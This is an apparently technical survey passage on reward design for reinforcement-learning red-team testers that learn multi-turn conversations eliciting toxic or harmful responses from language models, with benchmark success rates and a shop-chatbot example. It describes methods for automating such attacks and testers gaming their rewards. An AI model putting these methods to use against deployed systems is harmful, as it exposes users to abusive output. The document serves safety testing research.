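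The credit assignment problem is working out which actions deserve the reward. Giving every turn equal credit is imprecise but correct on average. If all eight conversations open with the same greeting, the greeting gets 2.65 once and −0.38 seven times, which adds up to zero. But the tester needs many conversations before such errors cancel. *Not All Turns Matter* reports that only a few turns drive success, and that these vary with the stage of the conversation and the target. If so, equal credit would give most of the reward for a success to turns that contributed little.

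### Scoring each turn on its own

The simplest dense reward treats each turn as a separate test. According to Xiong and colleagues, earlier testers trained for multi-turn conversations, including HARM and MTSA, work roughly this way. The tester writes several alternative messages for a turn, the judge scores the target's response to each, and training makes the best-scoring messages more probable. The tester can learn from every turn, even if no conversation succeeds.

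This method is greedy: it favours the message with the highest immediate score. Suppose one opening message gets a curt reply from the shop's chatbot, which the judge scores 0.3, but only 10% of the conversations it starts later lead to an insult. Another gets a polite reply, which scores 0.1, but 40% of its conversations lead to an insult. Greedy training favours the first message, although the second is four times as likely to expose the failure.

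The judge's scores may also be uninformative until the end. Xiong and colleagues averaged the scores at each turn across successful conversations and found that they rose sharply only in the final turn. A greedy tester would get almost the same score for early messages that prepared a success as for ones that did nothing.

In their comparison, a tester trained with GRPO on the outcome alone achieved 81.43% of goals on average, versus 67.31% for MTSA and 47.14% for Siren, which were both trained turn by turn. These methods differ in more than their rewards, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of training turn by turn.

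### Adding per-turn rewards to the outcome

TROJail, which Xiong and colleagues presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL in 2026, keeps the outcome reward and adds two terms for each turn. One withholds credit from a message that the target refuses, and the other gives more credit when the response is closer in content to the goal. The credit for a turn is

outcome advantage + λ × process advantage

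where λ sets the weight of the added terms. The outcome advantage is the same for every turn. The process advantage is the sum of the added rewards from that turn to the end, after normalisation across all turns in the group.

Suppose a failed three-turn conversation has an outcome advantage of −0.38 and normalised added rewards of −0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The process advantages are 0.6, 1.1 and 0.9. With λ = 0.5, the three messages get combined advantages of about −0.08, 0.17 and 0.07, so training makes the second and third more probable even though the conversation failed.

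Rewarding every turn requires the designer to decide in advance what counts as progress, unless the rewards are inferred from outcomes. To infer them, a second model learns which conversations succeed, using only the final results as labels. In PRIME, which Xiong and colleagues adopted for this comparison, the reward for each token depends on how much more probable this second model makes it than a reference model does. The tester therefore gets a reward for every token without anyone labelling individual turns. These rewards are most useful when successes are rare, but they are also likely to be least reliable then, because the second model has few successes to learn from.

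Xiong and colleagues compared the three kinds of reward on 543 goals from three collections. For each goal, they allowed three conversations of up to five turns. Each row for a target shows the average of the success rates on the three collections.

| Target | Outcome only | Outcome and inferred rewards | Outcome and TROJail's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.24% | 71.13% | 80.61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.09% | 93.11% | 92.26% |
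| Gemma-2-9B | 65.39% | 76.75% | 77.75% |
| Mistral-7B | 89.00% | 93.71% | 94.28% |
| Average | 81.43% | 83.68% | 86.23% |

On average, both denser versions beat the outcome reward alone, but almost two thirds of TROJail's 4.8-point gain comes from Gemma. Against Llama and Qwen, the added terms made hardly any difference, and on Qwen's HarmBench goals the outcome reward alone did slightly better (94.17% against 92.00%). With 200 goals, a gap of 2 points could easily be due to chance.

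The inferred rewards made the tester less successful against Llama. Its success rate fell from 83.83% to 73.50% on HarmBench, and from 78.13% to 66.55% on StrongREJECT, another collection of harmful requests. Llama's difficulty probably doesn't explain the drop by leaving too few successes for the second model to learn from, because Gemma was even harder for the tester with only an outcome reward, and there the inferred rewards added 11 points. A single bad training run could also explain the result, and only repeated training would rule that out.

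Xiong and colleagues also tested each added term separately, using Gemma as the target.

| Reward | Average success against Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 65.39% |
| Outcome and refusal term | 75.50% |
| Outcome and relevance term | 70.43% |
| Outcome and both terms | 77.75% |

The refusal term alone accounts for about 10 of the 12 points. The separate gains add up to 15 points, more than the two terms achieve together, so their effects partly overlap. The ablation was run against Gemma, the target on which the added terms helped most. Against Llama they added only 1.4 points, so the ablation shows which term mattered on Gemma but little about when the terms help.

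### Splitting credit into immediate and future parts

When each turn has its own reward, giving every turn the conversation's total creates a new error, because a message can receive credit for rewards the tester earned before sending it. If a group consists of two three-turn conversations with undiscounted totals of 1.0 and 0.9, their advantages are +1 and −1 despite the small difference.

| Turn | Score in first conversation | Score in second conversation | Advantages from the whole total | Advantages from this turn onwards |
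|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | +1 and −1 | +1 and −1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | +1 and −1 | −1 and +1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | +1 and −1 | −1 and +1 |

If each message is credited with the conversation's total reward, training makes the last two messages of the first conversation more probable, although they achieved almost nothing. It also discourages the messages in the second conversation that led to a score of 0.7. Crediting each message only with rewards from its own turn and later turns corrects this. A pure outcome reward doesn't have this particular problem because there are no earlier rewards to misattribute.

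Park and colleagues call their version of this correction decomposed credit GRPO, or DC-GRPO. It starts from the fact that the total from turn t onwards equals the current reward plus the discounted total of what follows:

Rₜ = rₜ + γRₜ₊₁

Each part becomes a credit of its own. The immediate credit compares the current reward with the group's average for the same turn, and the future credit does the same with the total of the later turns. Both are divided by their standard deviations, and the advantage is a weighted sum:

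advantage = w₁ × immediate credit + w₂ × future credit

In the fixed-weight version, w₁ is 1 and the designer chooses w₂. The other version normalises the whole remaining total, so both weights in effect depend on the group's spread. The difference matters when scores in a turn barely vary. If their standard deviation is 0.02, a score only 0.02 above average gets an immediate credit of 1. With fixed weights, that counts as much as a later total one standard deviation above average. If the standard deviation of the whole remaining total is 0.5, the second version gives that immediate credit a weight of only 0.04.

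Setting w₂ to 0 removes future credit and leaves a greedy tester. This isolates the effect of greed much better than comparing different methods. Park and colleagues trained four testers against Llama and then tried them on other targets. The table's last column shows results for gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that was much harder to provoke. The testers again had three conversations of up to five turns for each goal, and the rates are averages over three collections of goals.

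| Weight of future credit | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen, Gemma and Mistral | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 90.6% | 87.9% | 28.8% |
| 0.5 | 95.9% | 96.6% | 29.1% |
| 1 | 97.3% | 98.1% | 21.5% |
| Set by the group's spread | 97.8% | 98.4% | 14.2% |

Future credit helped against the training target and the three models of similar difficulty. But against gpt-oss-20b, the greedy tester succeeded twice as often as the version that did best against the other models. Perhaps planning over several turns adapts a tester more closely to the target it trained against, but one training run per version is too little to establish that. Success rates against gpt-oss-20b were low in this comparison, but testers trained directly against it succeeded with between 88% and 96% of goals, so the method can work on that model.

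Park and colleagues also compared DC-GRPO with a tester that gave every turn the same credit, based on the score of the last response. With three conversations per goal, the fixed-weight version led by only 1.3 points against Llama and by an average of 1.2 points against the other three models. These leads may not be meaningful, because the paper reports two sets of results for what appears to be the same fixed-weight method, and those differ by about as much. The differences were clearer with one conversation per goal.

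| Target | Last response decides credit for all turns | DC-GRPO, fixed weights | DC-GRPO, weights set by spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 93.9% | 92.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.6% | 75.3% | 81.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 92.8% | 93.3% | 91.3% |

Allowing three attempts per goal can hide differences in how reliably testers succeed in a single attempt. This may also apply to the TROJail comparison, which allowed three. In both comparisons, most of the gain came against Gemma. Against Qwen and Mistral, the outcome reward already led to success in more than nine out of ten conversations, so finer credit had little room to improve on it.

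Park and colleagues report an average of 98.26% for DC-GRPO, compared with 86.23% for TROJail, but much of this lead is unrelated to credit assignment. Their tester was Qwen3-4B, a newer and larger model than the Qwen2.5-3B used by Xiong and colleagues. With Qwen2.5-3B, DC-GRPO averages about 89%. The choice of training targets, however, favoured TROJail, because its 86.23% comes from testers trained separately against each target, while Park and colleagues trained theirs only against Llama. A TROJail tester trained only against Llama averages about 82%. With the same tester model and training target, DC-GRPO therefore leads by about 7 points rather than 12, and other differences between the two set-ups may account for part of that.

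DC-GRPO also changes the tester's goal. Its return is the sum of the judge's scores over all five turns, and conversations continue after a success, so the tester can get a higher return from a chatbot that is curt throughout than from one late insult. An early insult leaves more turns in which to score again. This fits the finding that DC-GRPO's successes came after 1.67 turns on average, while SEMA, which rewards the final turn, took 3.06. However, these averages exclude failures, and the two testers used different models.

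### Removing a turn or a word to measure its effect

DC-GRPO still credits a message with everything that happens after it, including things that would have happened anyway. *Not All Turns Matter* estimates each turn's contribution to a successful conversation more directly, by masking that turn and measuring how much the score changes. If a conversation scores 0.9 in full, 0.85 without turn 1 and 0.3 without turn 2, turn 1 contributed 0.05 and turn 2 contributed 0.6. Failed conversations have no success to divide among the turns, so the method penalizes their turns based on the tester's message and on whether the target refused.

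Belaire and colleagues apply the same idea to individual tokens. In their system, an upper policy writes the guides and a lower policy writes the messages. The upper policy gets a reward after each turn, and a critic estimates what later turns will add. A reward per turn still comes too late for the lower policy because it covers dozens of tokens at once.

They therefore wait until the target has responded and then score the message again with a token masked:

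token's reward = value of the full message − value of the message without the token

The value here is the harm score of the response, minus the harm score of the message, plus a measure of how closely the message follows the guide. Suppose a customer asks "Do you think I'm stupid?" and the shop's chatbot answers "Yes, definitely." The judge scores the answer 0.9 with the full question and 0.1 with "stupid" masked, so the word adds 0.8 to the value. If masking the word also lowers the question's harm score from 0.2 to 0.05, the word's contribution drops by 0.15 to 0.65, before counting the guide term.

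Masking one token at a time fails when two tokens have the same effect. If a message contains two rude words, it is still rude when either one is masked, so neither seems to matter. Belaire and colleagues therefore mask pairs as well and average the differences over all the masks that include a given token. A message of 40 tokens has 780 pairs, so to save time they mask only the tokens with the highest attention weights in the guard model. With ten such tokens, they check 45 pairs and 10 single tokens.

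The judge reads the masked message next to the target's original response, and the target never answers the masked version. The reward therefore measures how masking changes the judge's assessment, which may differ from what made the target respond as it did. The example with "Yes, definitely" works because the answer is harmless without the question. If the chatbot had written "You're an idiot", the response would score about 0.95 whichever word was masked. No token would get much credit for the insult, and the lower policy would learn mainly from the message's own harm score and its similarity to the guide. Sending each masked message to the target would show what caused the insult, but even a ten-token message would require 55 extra responses.

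Belaire and colleagues found that masking with pairs produced a better tester than masking single tokens, spreading the reward evenly over the message or letting it decay exponentially. Against Llama without memory, the success rate was 40.7% when they trained only the upper policy, 47.0% when they trained only the lower one, and 75.2% when they trained both. Training the lower policy evidently matters a great deal, but these figures don't show how much of the benefit comes from rewarding tokens separately, because none of the three testers had a trained lower policy with one reward per message.

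### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

All these dense rewards could in principle teach the tester to pursue something other than success. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that avoids this. The designer first chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives every state a number, for example an estimate of how promising the conversation looks. Each step from state s to state s′ then earns a bonus of

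γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the task's own reward. Ng and colleagues proved that this bonus doesn't change which policies are best, whatever potential the designer picks.

The reason is that the bonuses cancel. With a discount factor of 1, the first step adds Φ(s₁) and subtracts Φ(s₀), the second adds Φ(s₂) and subtracts Φ(s₁), and so on. Each step takes back what the previous one paid out, which is how *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains the result. After T steps, with any discount factor, the discounted bonuses add up to

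γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The starting state is the same whatever the tester does, so Φ(s₀) can't favour one policy over another. In a task that never ends, the other term goes to zero when γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the result in terms of action values. Shaping lowers the best achievable value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the actions keep the same order.

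When a conversation ends, the last state's potential remains in the total reward unless it is zero. Grzes (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, proposed setting the potential of every terminal state to zero, so that the final step subtracts the previous state's potential.

This solves the problem of the tester that earned more by keeping the chatbot curt than by getting an insult. Suppose the task's reward is 1 for an insult and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor is 1. The potential is the judge's score for the latest response, set to 0 at the start and end of the conversation.

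| Turn | Five responses of 0.4: reward with bonus | 0.1, then 0.9: reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 | 0 + 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| 3 | 0 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 | – |
| 4 | 0 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 | – |
| 5 | 0 + 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 | – |
| Total | 0 | 1 |

The tester still learns after turn 1 that a response scoring 0.4 is more promising than one scoring 0.1, but it earns nothing overall by prolonging the conversation. The bonuses also cancel out with a discount factor of 0.9, as long as they are calculated with the same factor. For the curt conversation, the five bonuses become 0.36, −0.04, −0.04, −0.04 and −0.40, and their discounted sum is still zero.

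If the designer forgets to set the last potential to zero, the tester may avoid success again. Suppose one way of talking reliably ends with a response that scores 0.45, just below the threshold. Another has a 20% chance of ending with an insult that scores 0.9 and otherwise ends with a response that scores 0. With the last potential left in, the first is worth 0.45 and the second 0.2 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.38, so the tester gets more reward by never succeeding. Setting the last potential to zero changes these values to 0 and 0.2.

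If the turn limit is part of the task, reaching it is a true ending, so the potential must be zero there too. If the limit only truncates the episode, the potential keeps its value, and the critic's estimate of the remaining shaped reward compensates for it.

The potential can depend on the whole conversation, because the state contains the full history. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also extends the guarantee to potentials that depend on the history of states. For example, the shop could use the highest score so far, or an estimate of the chance that the chatbot will insult the customer before the conversation ends.

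### Where the guarantee stops

Most published rewards for testers don't have this form. TROJail's two terms reward each turn on its own, and no later turn subtracts that reward. The same is true of Belaire and colleagues' per-turn reward. Their token-level reward is the difference between a message with and without a token, not between one state and the next, so the terms don't cancel over a conversation. The inferred rewards have no such guarantee either, because their total depends on what the tester writes.

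The theorem also has a converse part. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* concludes that any change other than rescaling the reward or adding a bonus that comes from a potential may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the task. Suppose the shop rewards its tester for every rise in the chatbot's rudeness but deducts nothing when rudeness falls. If the rudeness score alternates between 0.1 and 0.4, the tester receives 0.3 every second turn for as long as the conversation lasts. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that did not come from a potential.

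A term without the guarantee can still be useful, as TROJail's results show, and some designers give up the guarantee on purpose. If the task rewards only success, γ is 1 and the terminal potential is zero, all conversations that miss the goal get the same total. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023), a paper on learning from simplified versions of a task, therefore keeps non-zero potentials at the end to speed up learning. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) mentions another option, which is to gradually reduce the weight of the added rewards to zero, so that only the task's own reward remains at the end of training.

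Plain GRPO uses one total reward per conversation, and all conversations in a group start from the same goal. With a discount factor of 1, a correct potential-based bonus adds the same constant to each total, so the advantages don't change. If all 32 conversations in a group fail, their rewards are still equal. The bonus can help only if the method credits turns separately, as PPO does with its critic and DC-GRPO does by comparing turns.

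Separate credit brings back the risk, because normalisation can scale a bonus and its later deduction differently, so that they no longer cancel. Suppose a conversation's bonus in turn 1 is 0.4 above the group's average, and the later deduction leaves its remaining total 0.4 below average. If the standard deviation is 0.1 for the rewards in turn 1 and 0.4 for the later totals, the fixed-weight version of DC-GRPO turns the bonus into +4 and the deduction into −1 when both weights are 1. The tester then gets a net credit of 3, although the deduction should have cancelled the bonus.

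Normalisation can also give a small bonus as much influence as a success. Suppose four conversations all fail, and an added term that doesn't cancel leaves them with totals of 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.005. After normalisation, their advantages are about −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73, the same as if only the fourth had succeeded. When successes are rare, most groups contain only failures, so the added term determines nearly everything the tester learns. TROJail normalises the outcome and the added rewards separately, which lets λ limit the influence of the added rewards relative to a success. But when every outcome in a group is the same, the added rewards are still the only signal.

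## Rewarding conversations that are likely to occur

Most of the rewards described so far depend on what the target writes, and few depend on whether a customer would ever send the tester's message. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) states the simplest version of this objective, in which a message's reward is the average toxicity score of the target's responses to it and training maximises the expected reward. The shop's tester would therefore get the same reward for provoking an insult with a string of random symbols as with a question about a late parcel.

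Natural sentences are a tiny fraction of all possible strings, so a search that ignores naturalness easily produces unnatural ones. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) notes that popular optimisation methods often produce gibberish, which is easy to detect and defend against. The shop could block such messages with a simple filter and still not know about the late parcel.

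### Likely failures and worst-case failures

A search for any failure tends to find uninteresting ones. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car, which can always swerve into our lane at the last moment and cause an unavoidable collision. They therefore look for the most likely failure, whereas earlier search methods looked for the one with the lowest "robustness", a measure of how safely the system stays within its requirements.

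For the shop, the worst case might be a customer who spends an hour coaxing the chatbot into playing a rude character. The most likely failure might be a curt remark to someone who has asked about the same refund three times. The worst case matters if people attack the chatbot on purpose, as they did with Tay, because attackers choose messages that work, even if ordinary customers would hardly ever write them. A reward for likely conversations is better suited to finding failures that customers trigger by accident.

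### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing comes from aviation. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues used it on prototypes of ACAS X, software that advises pilots when aircraft come too close to each other, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. The tester controls the random events in a simulation, such as wind or the behaviour of other actors, and looks for the likeliest sequence that ends in a near-collision. Its reward has three cases:

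- R_E, if the simulation ends in a failure
- −d, if the simulation ends without a failure
- log p(x | s), at every other step

R_E is a non-negative constant, and *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) notes that it is generally 0. The miss distance d measures how far the simulation was from a failure when it ended. The third line is the log probability of event x in state s, according to a model of the environment.

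Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the sum ranks whole sequences by how likely they are. Suppose the shop's tester can provoke an insult with two messages that each have a probability of 0.2, or with a single message with a probability of 0.01. The first route has a log-probability of −1.61 − 1.61 = −3.22, and the second has −4.61. The longer route scores higher because its total probability is 0.04, four times that of the shorter one.

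The miss penalty has to be large enough for this to work. Suppose a conversation has two ordinary messages, each with a probability of 0.5, and ends politely. The log-probabilities sum to −1.39. Subtracting a miss distance of 1 gives −2.39, which is better than the total for either route to an insult. With a miss distance of 10, the total is −11.39, which is worse than both. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) warn in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* that a tester rewarded for likely actions may learn to take only likely actions and never reach a failure.

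*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) avoided the problem with a very large penalty for runs that end without a collision. In its simulation, a car approaches a crosswalk while the tester controls the pedestrians and the noise in the car's sensors. The tester receives a reward of 0 for a collision. Otherwise, it receives −10,000 minus 1,000 times the distance between car and pedestrian, so it can learn which unsuccessful runs came closer to a collision. The tester found collisions in which the car failed to react because its software ignored anyone who was not yet in the road.

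Distance to an insult is harder to define than distance to a pedestrian. The gap between the judge's highest score and the threshold could serve as the distance, but it would include all the judge's errors. Unlike a potential-based bonus, this penalty does not cancel out, so if its fixed part is too small, a tester facing an unpredictable chatbot might learn to produce reliable near misses instead of insults.

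The original reward also treats all failures alike. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues point out that once the tester has found a failure, all further effort goes into making it more likely. A common mild insult therefore ranks above a rare vicious one. The study of flight management systems changes the reward to count severity as well as likelihood, which would suit the shop better.

Another extension runs two systems side by side and searches for the most likely events that make one fail but not the other. A developer could use it to look for insults that this month's version of a chatbot produces but last month's did not.

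### The reward in ASTPrompter

*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) brought adaptive stress testing to language models. It looks for text that leads a model into toxic output and that the model itself would be likely to write. The paper first restates the general reward, but the second line of the formula differs from the original.

| Case | Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues | Hardy and colleagues, as printed |
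|---|---|---|
| First line | The run has ended in a failure: R_E | The new state is a failure and the old state is terminal: R_e |
| Second line | The run has ended without a failure: −d | The new state is a failure and the old state isn't terminal: a measure of closeness to failure |
| Third line | Otherwise: log-probability of the event | Otherwise: log-probability of the tester's text |

Read literally, the printed version does not penalize a conversation that ends without a failure. It measures closeness to failure only when the failure has already happened, so there is nothing left to distinguish. This is probably a mistake. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives the same conditions as the original, with the penalty for runs that reach the time limit without a failure.

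The slip has no effect on the experiments, because Hardy and colleagues trained with a different formula:

reward = α × toxicity of the response + ζ × toxicity of the tester's text and the response together + γ × (log-probability of the tester's text / its length)

γ is a weight here, not a discount factor. Detoxify, a publicly available toxicity classifier, supplies both toxicity scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The second term is meant for pairs of texts that are toxic together although neither is toxic alone, such as "Do you think I'm stupid?" and "Yes, definitely." The target supplies the probability in the third term.

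Dividing a text's log-probability by its length in tokens gives the average log-probability per token. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale, where lower values mean more likely text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token was, on average, equal to that of an even choice among 20 tokens, which corresponds to an average log-probability of about −3 (using the natural logarithm).

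Averaging the log-probability over tokens means that the reward no longer ranks conversations by total probability. Suppose one message has 5 tokens with a log-probability of −2 each and another has 20 tokens with −1 each. The totals are −10 and −20, so the short message is about 22,000 times as likely, but the long one has the higher average. Averaging is still useful because each additional token lowers the total, so rewarding total probability would push the tester towards very short messages.

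The working reward also has no bonus for reaching a failure and no penalty for missing one. Hardy and colleagues argue that the toxicity terms serve this purpose, since they are close to zero for safe text and dominate when the text is highly unsafe. Whether they dominate depends on the weights. If all three weights are 1, an insult with both toxicity scores at 0.9 and an average log-probability of −4 earns −2.2, while a polite exchange with toxicity scores of 0 and an average log-probability of −2 earns −2.0, so training would favor the polite exchange. If γ, the weight on log-probability, is lowered to 0.5, the insult earns −0.2 and the polite exchange earns −1.0, so training would favor the insult.

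### Three turns from an ordinary Reddit conversation

Hardy and colleagues start each episode with text from a collection of Reddit conversations, excluding any text that Detoxify scored as toxic. In each turn, the tester continues the text, and then the target continues it further. Every episode has three turns, even if the target produces something toxic before the last one.

During training, the tester writes two alternative continuations at each turn, the target responds to both, and each branch then splits in two again. Three turns produce 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 pairs, or 14 responses. Identity preference optimization (IPO) then makes the continuation with the higher reward in each pair more probable relative to the other, while limiting how far the tester moves from its starting model.

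As described, the ranking uses only the response in the same turn, so a continuation that sets up a failure two turns later gets no credit for it. This makes the training greedy in the sense discussed earlier, even though the conversations have several turns.

During evaluation, the tester writes a single continuation per turn, starting from Reddit texts that were not used in training. Hardy and colleagues compared it with an untrained model, a model fine-tuned on prompts already known to elicit toxic text, and prompts written by people. The table gives the share of responses with a toxicity score above 0.5 and, in brackets, the log-perplexity of the tester's text according to the target.

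| Source of the tester's text | GPT-2 | TinyLlama | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester trained against the same target | 33.3% (3.10) | 88.8% (2.09) | 8.0% (2.80) |
| Tester trained against GPT-2 | as above | 32.6% (4.08) | 45.4% (4.94) |
| Untrained model | 2.7% (3.08) | 2.9% (2.57) | 2.2% (3.17) |
| Model fine-tuned on known prompts | 11.4% (4.05) | 12.4% (3.59) | 14.0% (3.72) |
| Human-written prompts | 4.3% (4.45) | 8.1% (5.73) | 9.0% (4.90) |

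Against GPT-2 and TinyLlama, a small open model, the trained testers provoke far more toxic text than any alternative. Their own text is about as likely as the untrained model's, or more likely.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B, the largest target, are less convincing because no tester in this comparison achieved a high success rate with likely text. The tester trained against Llama writes likely text, but its success rate of 8.0% is below those of the fine-tuned model and the human-written prompts. The tester trained against GPT-2 reaches 45.4%, but its text is as unlikely under Llama as the human-written prompts. Each result also comes from a single training run.

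Hardy and colleagues then removed one term of the reward at a time, with GPT-2 as both tester and target.

| Reward | Toxic responses | Tester's text and response toxic together | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 33.3% | 85.9% | 3.10 |
| Without toxicity of the response | 29.1% | 83.8% | 2.89 |
| Without toxicity of both texts together | 4.5% | 9.0% | 2.75 |
| Without likelihood | 74.9% | 93.4% | 3.97 |

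Dropping the likelihood term more than doubles the success rate, but it also raises the perplexity of the tester's text to about 2.4 times its previous level. In a separate experiment with TinyLlama, Hardy and colleagues trained testers with several values of γ and found the same trade-off. The target's responses were less toxic when likelihood was weighted more heavily. A team could report twice the success rate against the same target by choosing a different γ, so a success rate from such a tester means little without the likelihood of its messages.

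### Harmful wording in the tester's own message

The term for both texts together matters most. Without it, success falls to 4.5%, close to the untrained model's 2.7%. Hardy and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of toxic responses early in training, which leaves a tester little to learn from unless it also explores toxic text of its own.

However, the term also rewards the tester for its own toxicity. With the full reward, the tester's text and the target's response were toxic when combined in 85.9% of cases, while the response alone was toxic in 33.3%. In at least half of all cases, therefore, the combined text counted as toxic but the response did not. Some of these cases may be harmless texts that become harmful together, but a tester that simply swears would produce the same gap.

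Belaire and colleagues' reward instead subtracts the harm in the tester's message. Suppose α and ζ are both 1, and the combined text always scores as high as the more toxic of its two parts. Leaving out likelihood, the two designs reward the shop's tester as follows.

| Harm in the message | Harm in the response | Hardy and colleagues | Belaire and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
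| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.05 |

In the second row, the chatbot may only be echoing a word the customer used. The additive reward scores this like an unprovoked insult, while the difference is zero. In the third row, the chatbot stays polite to an abusive customer, but the additive reward is still more than half its value in the first two rows.

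The difference can still capture harm that arises when two harmless texts are combined, because Belaire and colleagues' judge reads the whole conversation. Subtracting the message's own score from the combined score would have a similar effect in ASTPrompter.

Belaire and colleagues also trained a tester without the subtraction, rewarding it only for the target's harm, and found that this did not make its messages less detectable. They conclude that a target can be better at recognising harm than at responding to it safely.

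Harmless wording is not necessarily likely wording, however. A message can be polite but too contrived for anyone to send, and an angry message can be ordinary when a shop has lost a parcel. In tests of up to thirty turns, Belaire and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 13.3 for their main tester and called it low, but four of the seven rival methods scored lower, between 6.9 and 12.3. Their penalty also discourages a tester from writing like an angry customer, whereas a likelihood term would keep such messages in the test if its probabilities came from real complaints.

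### Probability under the target and frequency among users

ASTPrompter takes the probabilities from the target. All of its targets were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as chat assistants. The choice makes sense for such a model because, when it continues its own text, it may well generate a passage to which it assigns a high probability and then produce something toxic.

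A low perplexity doesn't show that a failure is common among users. The probability that a shop's chatbot assigns to "wheres my parcel" reflects the texts it learned from, and its chat training mainly shaped its own responses rather than its predictions of customers' messages. It may give a low probability to misspelled complaints that arrive every day and a high one to tidy sentences that few customers write.

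The original method is more demanding because it uses a model of the environment. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues say this model can come from expert knowledge or from data, and Koren and colleagues list the need for accurate models of all actors among the method's limits. Even the simple crosswalk study assumes that pedestrians on average keep walking as they were, which Koren and colleagues admit is unrealistic. For the shop, the equivalent would be a language model trained on past customer messages. Those messages reflect how customers wrote to the old system, so the shop would need to check the model's estimates after each major change.

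Other testers use likelihood only to keep their messages readable. The study of investigator agents adds a cross-entropy term, the average of −log p(x) over the tester's messages x, where p(x) is the probability an ordinary language model assigns to x. *Active Attacks* (2025) keeps messages natural and comprehensible with a KL penalty like the one Perez and colleagues used to limit drift.

Unlike a pure likelihood term, a KL penalty gives the tester a reason to vary its wording. Suppose ten messages each have a probability of 0.01 under the language model. The likelihood term penalizes cross-entropy, which is 4.61 both for a tester that always sends the same message and for one that uses all ten equally often. The KL penalty is 4.61 for the first tester but only 2.30 for the second, because KL divergence subtracts the tester's own entropy from the cross-entropy. The reward of adaptive stress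 testing also gives no reason to vary the wording.

The likeliest single conversation may be a poor guide to how often a failure occurs. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer value the most likely failure partly because its probability is an upper limit for every other failure. But that limit applies to each exact sequence, not to their combined probability. If one insult has a single trigger that occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations, and another has 500 different triggers that each occur in 1 of 100,000, the stress test would report the first insult even though the second is 50 times as common.

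The investigator study suggests a way around this. With a suitable prior and likelihood, its objective moves the tester towards the posterior distribution, which is the probability of each message given the target's response. Suppose 2% of customers send a certain ordinary message, which draws an insult from the target 1% of the time, and 0.01% send an odd one, which draws an insult half the time. The ordinary message then leads to an insult in 0.02% of all conversations and the odd one in 0.005%, so the tester should send the ordinary message four times out of five, whereas a tester rewarded only for harm would always send the odd one.

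A further step is to estimate the frequency itself. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has proposed doing this with testers trained by reinforcement learning to write realistic prompts, according to its entry on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page. The method would give a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses meet a given description. This bound would be useful to the shop only if the prompts were realistic for its own customers.

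## Rewarding variety in the failures found

A reward for likely conversations can still lead a tester to keep repeating the most likely one. Most of the other rewards have the same weakness because they score each conversation without regard to what the tester has already found.

### Why the highest reward leads to a single failure

Suppose one message gets the shop's chatbot to mock a customer's spelling, which the judge scores 0.9, and another gets it to call a customer a liar, which scores 0.8. If the tester sends the first message with probability p and the second otherwise, its expected reward is

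0.9p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 + 0.1p

This keeps growing until p = 1, so the best policy sends only the first message. The best policy would be the same even if the two scores differed by only 0.001, which is well within the judge's noise.

If both messages scored exactly 0.9, any mixture of them would score equally well, but training would probably still settle on one. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues explain in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) that once a tester has found a few messages that work, training reinforces them, and the reward gives the tester no incentive to find new ones.

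A tester that samples in proportion to reward gives each message a probability equal to its share of the total reward. The first message has a probability of 0.9/1.7, or about 53%, and the second has 0.8/1.7, or about 47%, so both failures turn up within a few conversations.

The KL penalty that Perez and colleagues used in 2022 goes some way towards this. In theory, the best policy under such a penalty gives each message a probability proportional to

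probability under the original model × e^(reward / β)

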